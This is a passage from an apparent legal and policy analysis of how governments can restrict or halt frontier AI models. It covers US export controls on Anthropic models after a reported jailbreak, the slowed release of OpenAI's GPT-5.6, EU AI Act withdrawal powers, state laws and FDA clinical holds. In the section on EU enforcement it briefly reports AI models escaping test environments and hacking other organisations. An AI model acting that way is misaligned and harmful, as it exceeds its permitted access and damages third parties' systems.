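The government's best argument for controlling access itself is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities this way. If access is enough to copy much of what a model can do, the distinction between using the model and receiving it is less clear.

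*Harvard Law Review*'s essay partly answers these arguments. Lutnick's letter named the models rather than particular answers, and BIS has said that merely potential access to technology isn't a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. That exclusion applies even though people can sometimes recover the source code from object code, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count for more.

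The government's case is stronger on the facts than on the law. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. A foreign intelligence service would want such a tool, and Mayer Brown accepts that the risk finding has a factual basis in the public record. If officials believed that Fable 5's safeguards had failed, they had reason to go beyond a ban on a few hostile countries, which a spy could evade by posing as a customer from elsewhere. They had also asked for a voluntary withdrawal before ordering one. If they were wrong, they could restore the model, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

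All of this justifies a short precautionary halt better than one of 18 days. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Once both sides could compare Fable 5's output with that of models still on the market, the case for keeping Fable 5 withdrawn depended on finding a real difference, and Anthropic found none.

### Who reviewed the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July that there had been no interagency review of the order and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments have a formal say when a company applies for a licence. But for is-informed letters, Kessler said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process".

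He is probably right about section 744.22(b), which doesn't mention such a review. But his answer doesn't address section 4817, which requires agencies to identify a technology together before the secretary can control it. That duty is separate from the review of licence applications, and a department can't meet it just by showing that its letters don't need other departments' signatures. In practice, several agencies did take part on 12 June. Treasury and White House officials were on the calls and the National Security Agency looked at Amazon's findings, but no formal procedure determined whose technical judgement counted.

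Kessler also denied that the order was a reaction to a call from Amazon, saying it was based on an official evaluation of the risk of letting the model spread. When members asked whether BIS had done the evaluation itself, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is awkward for the government, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw, and the researchers may have reached this view only after the order. The testimony doesn't show what CAISI thought on the afternoon of 12 June.

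A member also asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary review. Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if they don't come forward. A developer that turns down a voluntary review now risks an order like the one Anthropic received. Kessler also described the restrictions as a step toward objective standards across the government, according to Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*.

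### How the order ended

Lutnick's first letter set out how to apply for a licence, but the requirement was to last "until further notice". Anthropic held daily virtual meetings with officials to find out what would satisfy them.

On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, in a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By naming organisations, Commerce avoided having to check each user's nationality. Fable 5 stayed restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted Fable 5's filters. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

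He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, describes a third letter in which he tied the decision to three promises. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The promises are the closest thing in the case to conditions for lifting the order, but they are mostly about future conduct, and none sets a test result that would have obliged Commerce to lift it.

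Anthropic published four commitments of its own on the same day:

- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research on AI security.
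- It will work with the government and other companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

These promises go well beyond the bypass that started the dispute. The order covered two models, but the government ended up with a lasting role in testing Anthropic's later ones.

The company also trained a new classifier for Fable 5. This smaller AI system monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests or answers. It stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well the model resists jailbreaks in general. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

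The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many. Fable 5 already had an unusually wide safety margin, meaning its filters were set to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic maintained that the behaviour in Amazon's report was routine defensive work. If so, the fix added little safety and made the model less useful to programmers, but if officials were right about the danger, the extra blocking was a modest drawback. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms and began drafting a common scheme with other companies for scoring how serious a jailbreak is.

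It remains unclear which of these steps persuaded Commerce, so another developer that received the same order would learn little from Anthropic's case about what it had to fix. Lutnick credited Anthropic with taking steps "in close coordination with the US government", according to Frenkel and Swanson, who saw the letter for *The New York Times*. In August, five senators were still asking what the criteria were for imposing, narrowing or lifting such restrictions, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates unacceptable risk (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They worried that unpredictable halts would push customers toward Chinese models, and pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. A share price is weak evidence that customers switched.

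## A request without legal force: the limited release of GPT-5.6

The order against Anthropic was still in force when the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, although no law required it to. Axios reported that the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

### The case by date

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had meetings at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages. According to Axios, it didn't expect officials to approve customers one by one or to limit the launch to around 20 of them.

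On Wednesday 24 June Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who had signed the Anthropic order 12 days earlier. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The next day, news broke that two White House offices, the ones responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy, had asked for a limited release. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to know whether the safeguards on models that capable were adequate.

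The limited release began on Friday 26 June. The chosen companies could use the model through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but ordinary ChatGPT users couldn't.

Accounts differ on how much say the government had over which customers got access. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the participants with the government. The company also described sending names to officials and getting feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI would keep the final decision if officials gave only feedback rather than approval, but the difference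 would be visible only if the two sides disagreed about a customer.

CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI announced the launch that night. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Altman had hoped for a gap of a "couple of weeks". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reported that he later credited "many changes" to a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. That description is too general to show whether the delay made the model safer.

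### What OpenAI accepted and what it rejected

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it agreed to the request because it considered a short limited release "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also wanted to help the administration develop "a repeatable process for future model releases".

OpenAI rejected this kind of government access process as a "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders, who could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them. But OpenAI didn't say at what point it would refuse a similar request, such as by setting a maximum length or a minimum standard of evidence.

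OpenAI's own safety framework had not ruled out a wider launch. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, fell short of the "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't assemble a complete working attack by itself. In its announcement, OpenAI still cited the limits of such tests as a reason for stronger safeguards and "a phased release". But Altman's post that day suggests that the government's request mattered more than this caution. He called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

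### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. According to Axios, a May draft included a request for developers to provide at least 90 days of access before public release. An essay in Just Security recounts that Trump pulled a draft in May, hours before its signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in the race with China.

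The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified method for measuring how good a model is at hacking, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency designates it a covered frontier model. The other was a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

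- ask the government whether a model it is developing meets that designation
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have it before the public does, and it doesn't define a trusted partner. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a model could in theory stay with trusted partners indefinitely.

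GPT-5.6 went through much the same stages before the framework existed. The government had access for about a month, followed by a small group of partners and then the general public. Negotiations determined the date of the general release, and the order would not have set one.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On 7 July, a White House official cited the order when denying that OpenAI had received clearance, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted."

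The clause is narrower than that reply suggests. It prevents agencies from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't stop them from halting a release under another law. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact, including the Commerce Department's export controls. It also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer couldn't sue simply because officials had ignored section 3(c).

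### Whether OpenAI was free to refuse

OpenAI had a legal right to refuse, because the two White House offices don't regulate companies, the order makes participation voluntary, and the framework was unfinished in June. But that right is less useful if refusing is likely to bring punishment.

OpenAI had already seen the government use two different powers against Anthropic, its closest competitor. On 12 June, Anthropic declined to withdraw its models and received a binding order the same afternoon. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the use of export controls against Anthropic as "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". It also points to Anthropic's earlier contract dispute with the Defense Department, after which the administration fought in court to label the company a supply-chain risk.

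The results of the order and the request also looked similar for a few days. On 26 June, the day OpenAI began its limited release, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Each company was then serving its most powerful new model to customers the government had vetted, but only Anthropic would have broken the law by serving anyone else.

At the House hearing on 14 July, Kessler linked requests to orders more explicitly, saying that BIS has "tools at our disposal". According to S&P Global, he was referring to developers that don't follow the route in the June executive order. A week earlier, the White House had insisted that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. The two positions seem hard to reconcile, since a company that skips a voluntary review has done nothing the order forbids.

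Kessler spoke five days after GPT-5.6's general release, so his remark can't explain why OpenAI agreed in June. It is more relevant to every developer that has since had to decide whether to agree to such a request.

OpenAI plausibly cooperated because it stood to gain. It began working with the administration on the release before the order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order can't be the whole explanation. *Just Security*'s "Chokepoint" essay argues that a partnership with the White House benefits large developers by letting them help write the rules and by protecting their position against smaller competitors. On the day Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI published its own paper on governing frontier AI. One of its executives told *Politico* that the company would lobby for mandatory evaluations, so agreeing to some official testing was a smaller concession than it would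 have been for a company that opposed it.

Cooperation may also have been the fastest way for OpenAI to reach general release. The company waited 13 days, less time than Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5, and never had to withdraw a publicly available product.

These benefits explain why OpenAI showed the government its model early, but they explain much less well why it accepted a customer list that it hadn't expected and openly disliked. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the later framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A company has more reason to want this when it has just seen what can happen to a company that is out of favor. The GPT-5.6 request therefore seems closer to a request backed by a threat than to a purely informal one, even though there is no evidence that an official threatened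 OpenAI directly.

### How the legal test for coercion applies

In free speech cases, American courts have developed a test for requests that are really threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked distributors for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. The state argued that distributors were free to ignore the advice, but the Supreme Court found that their compliance wasn't voluntary and that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

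The court returned to the question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, the gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with it. The justices unanimously ruled that this would violate the First Amendment if true. The test is whether an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The court discussed four factors that lower courts had used, none decisive alone. Applied to the GPT-5.6 request, they give mixed results.

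| Consideration | Evidence of coercion | Evidence of a free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Altman expected officials to approve customers one by one | OpenAI called it a request, and Altman described the talks as collaborative |
| The official's power | Lutnick, who had just used export controls on Anthropic, discussed the model with Altman | The two offices that made the request don't regulate companies |
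| How the company understood it | OpenAI accepted stricter limits than it had expected | OpenAI described its situation as voluntary |
| Mention of consequences | A competitor had just lost two models | Neither side has described a threat to OpenAI |

The White House offices' lack of regulatory power wouldn't settle whether the request was coercive, since the Rhode Island commission couldn't prosecute anyone itself either. But the evidence of a threat is much weaker than in *Vullo*, where the regulator allegedly proposed a specific trade in a private meeting. To show a threat, OpenAI would have to rely mostly on what the government had done to someone else.

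The larger difficulty is that the test protects only speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights are speech. GPT-5.6's customers never receive the weights, so a court would have to decide whether offering access to a model, or the answers it produces, counts as expression. Even if it did, the officials apparently wanted to keep hacking abilities away from criminals and foreign spies, which is very different from trying to suppress a book or punish a gun-rights group for its views.

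The test also works poorly when it is unclear whether the threatened action would be legal. Officials can normally warn a company that they will enforce a valid law for its proper purpose. A warning that the Commerce Department might restrict access to GPT-5.6 would look like ordinary enforcement if the department had that authority, but like pressure on the company to give up something it was entitled to do if the department didn't. The unresolved dispute over whether access to a model is an export therefore affects requests as well as orders.

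A coercion claim also needs someone willing to sue. The publishers brought *Bantam Books* and the NRA brought *Vullo*, while the distributors and insurers that had given in to pressure did not sue. OpenAI was both the company under pressure and the one whose product officials wanted to limit, and it had good commercial reasons to stay on friendly terms with the administration. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 13 days it was meant to shorten. For all these reasons, a coercion claim over GPT-5.6 would probably have failed, but OpenAI may still not have felt free to refuse.

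### Releases since August

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the framework, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). It would probably mirror the evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, in which case the handling of GPT-5.6 would be a precedent for later cases.

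The White House hasn't published the text, but people briefed on it described the main terms to Axios. The text covers closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies conduct the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

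During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If that is right, the review also restricts internal use of new models, which companies rely on to speed up their research. A developer that volunteers could lose as much as a month of that work. OpenAI didn't mention this loss when it described the limits on GPT-5.6.

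The first major test came on 3 September, when OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). According to Axios, it was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, so the company had its own reasons to go slowly. A phased release used to suggest that a developer was being careful. Since June it could also mean that the government had asked for one, and the phasing alone doesn't show which.

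The new review didn't keep GPT-6 Astra, a model with very strong hacking abilities, off the market for long, since the rollout began about a month after the framework was finished. The release is weaker evidence of how the government would treat a developer that disagreed with it. Six days after the rollout began, people familiar with the process told Axios that companies still didn't know how to engage the government, who would review their models, or exactly which models qualified. One described the definition as little more than an assumption that developers would know a frontier model when they made one. In *The Many Open Questions*, a mid-October *Lawfare* article, Conner (2026) still listed what the framework covers as an open question.

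### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress essay, in which he argues that the administration has created the "functional equivalent" of a licensing system. He says the government now decides what standards the models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them.

Critics with quite different politics agree that the government now has a licensing or preapproval system in practice. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the executive order had really set up an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that officials were building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) concluded from the request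 to OpenAI that the whole industry faced a new policy and that Anthropic had not been a special case.

The White House has the better legal argument. A licence requirement makes it illegal to act without permission, as it did for Anthropic in June, but OpenAI could have legally launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. The framework is also much narrower than most licensing systems, because it excludes open models and probably many less advanced ones. A developer can therefore avoid it by publishing a model's weights, even though that is the only kind of release that can't be reversed.

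Still, the critics' description fits what happened to OpenAI fairly well. The company had a finished model that it wanted to sell widely, but it waited until officials were satisfied. According to Nolan, smaller developers also worry about pressure from customers, who may prefer models they regard as "government-approved". A company that declined a review could then lose business even if the government did nothing.

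The government also has a legal reason to keep calling the process voluntary. The executive order cites no statute that would support mandatory approval, and *Just Security*'s "Chokepoint" essay predicts that courts would quickly block a permit system without one. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued for the framework's text on 1 September, argues that the administration set up the process with no legal authority at all (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). That objection is strong only if companies can't really say no, because officials don't need a statute to accept help that a company freely offers.

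The best evidence would be a developer that declined a review, or launched against officials' wishes, and suffered no consequences. The closest case is Anthropic's refusal in June, which ended in an order. That case involved a reported jailbreak and a model already on the market, so it doesn't prove that the government would treat a refusal before launch the same way, but it gives developers a good reason not to refuse. "Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of the pressure on the few companies at the frontier, but it overstates how settled the system is. Unlike most applicants for an ordinary licence, OpenAI didn't know the criteria and didn't get a decision it could challenge.

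The critics don't agree on what should replace the current arrangement. Thierer calls the process arbitrary and burdensome, while the *Just Security* essay that recounts the cancelled May signing objects that the final order's review isn't binding. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

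## Powers to restrict a model that are written into AI statutes

OpenAI had a legal right to refuse the White House's request to limit GPT-5.6. Under the EU's AI Act, officials can also "request" that a company withdraw a model, but the company risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. California's and New York's AI laws mostly require developers to publish and report certain information.

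### From evaluation to withdrawal under the EU AI Act

The powers in the European Act cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Companies that supply these models are "providers" under the Act. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale.

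The European Commission's AI Office normally starts by asking for documents. *Article 92* of the Act, in the Commission's online edition, lets the office evaluate the model itself if the documents don't show whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts is one reason to investigate. Before evaluating a model, the office must consult a board of member states' representatives. Any request for access to the model must state the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

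The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedural rules, lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Evaluators can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what they tested. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If the Commission appoints outside experts, the provider can object that they aren't independent.

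The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it asks for access, and again before it requests a measure, but the provider can't insist on one. The dialogue gives the provider a chance to avoid a halt by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make those commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The European rules are more specific than the Commerce Department's terms for Anthropic about when a closed case can reopen. The Commission can resume proceedings over a fine if, for example, the provider breaks its commitments, the decision to close the case relied on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

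If dialogue fails or the Commission skips it, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows three kinds of request, "where necessary and appropriate":

- that the provider comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- that it reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- that it restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

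Only the Commission's power to request risk mitigations has its own evidence threshold. Read literally, the AI Act requires an evaluation and a serious concern before the Commission can ask for a better filter, but not before it can ask for the model's withdrawal. This is backwards, because withdrawal does far more damage to a provider and its customers.

A court might well read limits into Article 93. The Act's introductory notes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, describe withdrawal as a way to enforce providers' obligations, which suggests that the Commission should first identify a breach. A provider could also use the phrase "necessary and appropriate" to argue that a milder measure would have been enough. But Article 93 doesn't define how dangerous a model has to be before the Commission can demand its withdrawal. It also sets no time limit on a restriction and no conditions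 for lifting one.

### Why a European request is an order

Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Commission request to withdraw a model therefore belongs on the fourth step of the scale from voluntary decisions to binding orders, even though the Act calls it a request.

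The fine is also the main way to enforce the request. If Harrow, the invented company, had a turnover of €2 billion and refused to withdraw H-4, the Commission could fine it up to €60 million, but nothing in Articles 92 to 94 or 101 lets officials switch the model off themselves. Harrow might be tempted to keep selling H-4 if the model earned much more than the fine in Europe. The Commission has to consider how long an infringement lasted when it sets a fine, so waiting would probably increase the fine. Defying the June export controls, by contrast, could have brought criminal penalties.

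### What the provider can demand

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that EU law already gave makers of ordinary products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets out these rights in Article 18. The authority must give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it makes a decision. It must then send the decision without delay, state the exact grounds for it, and explain what remedies are available and the deadlines for using them.

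Anthropic got 90 minutes in June, according to its side. Ten working days from 12 June would have ended on 26 June, the day Commerce began to ease its order.

The 10 days aren't guaranteed, however, because an authority can act before hearing the company if health, safety or another public interest protected by law makes the matter too urgent to wait. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the decision promptly. Officials who believed that hackers were about to exploit a jailbreak would surely use this exception. They would still have to give exact grounds, which Anthropic's engineers could have tested.

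The procedural rules of July 2026 give the Commission a faster way to keep a model off the market. Before it opens formal proceedings, it can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It must also make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. This emergency power has a clearer legal test than the ordinary power to request a withdrawal.

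A provider could challenge the legal basis of the emergency power. The AI Act required the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures. The power to keep a model off the market is arguably too large to create through procedural rules.

Providers have stronger rights when the Commission wants to fine them. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the provider can ask to see the Commission's file only at that stage. A company could therefore have to withdraw a model based on evidence it had seen only in summary, and get the underlying documents only if the Commission later sought to fine it.

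### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it has used them cautiously. Its enforcement guidance described informal technical talks with providers as a "first tool of choice" for checking compliance. The Commission also has few staff for anything more ambitious. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

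On 1 September the Commission announced that it had requested information from more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The requests covered topics including security, external testing and monitoring of models already on the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic attracted closer attention because their models had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. An OpenAI agent got into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

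Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the answers.

Under the July rules, the Commission uses formal proceedings to impose fines. Opening them wouldn't halt either company's models, and the Commission can request a withdrawal without them. A company therefore can't assume that its models won't be halted just because it isn't under investigation.

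### Models that escape before release

The summer's incidents happened during testing, where the Act's reach is least certain because it exempts research activities. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt the Act extends that far.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the European Commission's view that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out to Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. He found no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

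Even if the Commission is right about the duties, withdrawal is a poor remedy for this kind of accident, because nobody can withdraw or recall a model that was never on sale. An interim measure could block its launch, but the model could still do damage while the company tested it. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, also warned that a provider could shut down one model and carry on with another. He suggested that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until the provider fixes the problem. That would probably count as a risk-reduction measure, so the Commission would first need an evaluation that raised serious concern.

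The AI Office also depends on companies to report incidents. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office already has the legal power to recall dangerous models but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

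### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 93, and no state official can order a developer to hold a model back. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model when deploying it. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

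SB 53 can still indirectly require a developer to halt a release. If Harrow's published framework rules out releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a toxin, and H-4 can do this but Harrow releases it anyway, Harrow breaks the law as well as its own promise. The penalty comes after the release, and Harrow could have avoided it by writing a vaguer framework, so the law gives developers a reason to promise less.

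The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law. Under the final law, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, but it can't stop a release on the grounds that it considers the model dangerous. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

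Under the old ban, the developer would have judged first whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state would have argued afterwards that it was. The emergency shutdown power that California's governor proposed in November would be a much larger change, because officials could act while a model was still running.

### A federal bill that would block deployment

Among bills in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to creating a power to block a model's release. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part and gave the department the information it requested. A developer that broke the ban would owe at least $1 million a day.

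The bill would require testing but doesn't set a score that a model must reach. A developer could cooperate fully, get alarming results and apparently still deploy. The department would later send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. That would leave the hardest question, how dangerous a model must be before the government can stop it, to a later law. Amodei's proposed law addresses that question more directly by setting capability thresholds. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

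### Who decides, and with how much warning

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, allow regulators to order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. Violations can concern what a model says as well as its safety, so the power covers much more than severe risks. Britain relies on voluntary testing by UK AISI, which can't order a halt.

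| Law or bill | Who can stop a model? | On what evidence? | With what notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary request | European Commission | Whatever makes withdrawal "necessary and appropriate" | At least 10 working days to respond, unless urgent |
| EU procedural rules, interim measure | European Commission | An apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage | Possibly none, with a hearing and review afterwards |
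| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No official | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Congress, through a ban on developers that don't take part in testing | Failure to take part or provide information | The ban would apply before release |
| China's interim measures | The responsible regulators | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Normally an order to correct the violation first |

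American officials who want to stop a release on safety grounds therefore have no AI statute to use. The export controls on Anthropic and the request to OpenAI did not give either company a right to an explanation or a hearing before the halt began.

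## How a clinical hold stops a drug trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stops drug trials with a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. The FDA must give the company running the trial a written explanation within 30 days. The rules, which date largely from 1987, cover only drugs under trial. For drugs already on sale, the FDA usually starts with a request. In July 2025, it asked Sarepta Therapeutics to stop shipping a gene therapy, and the company at first declined.

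### The application and the 30-day wait

A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. The IND describes the animal tests, the way the drug is made, the plan for the trial and the doctors who will run it. The company or researcher responsible for the trial is called the "sponsor".

Under federal regulations published online in the eCFR, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a hold or lets the sponsor start sooner. The sponsor doesn't need a letter of approval.

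The FDA can also impose a hold later, during any phase. Phase 1 trials are usually small and test safety and dosage, while Phases 2 and 3 use larger groups to test whether the drug works.

FDA officials often raise concerns without ordering anything. Under the regulations, an FDA communication about problems in an application is "solely advisory" and doesn't oblige the sponsor to change its trial unless a hold order comes with it. Sponsors therefore always know whether they have received a request or an order. They still have good reason to listen to requests, because the division that gives the advice can also impose a hold.

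### What a hold stops, and on what grounds

If the FDA puts a hold on a proposed trial, nobody may receive the drug. If the trial is already running, the sponsor can't put new patients on the drug, and existing patients should come off it unless the FDA specifically lets them continue for their own safety. According to NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), the FDA may allow this if the potential benefits of continuing outweigh the risks.

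FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* distinguishes complete holds from partial ones, which stop only some of the work. The law firm Goodwin's *Clinical Holds* (2020) advises that if the problem is a contaminated batch, a sponsor with enough clean supplies can argue for a partial hold that lets the trial continue with the clean supplies. A hold order must name the studies it covers, a requirement the FDA added in 1987 after a commenter objected that one unqualified investigator shouldn't halt a study with six investigators.

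The FDA can put a Phase 1 trial on hold for five reasons:

- The trial exposes people to an "unreasonable and significant risk" of illness or injury.
- The investigators don't have the training and experience to run it.
- The brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application contains too little information to assess the risks.
- The trial is for a life-threatening disease and excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring.

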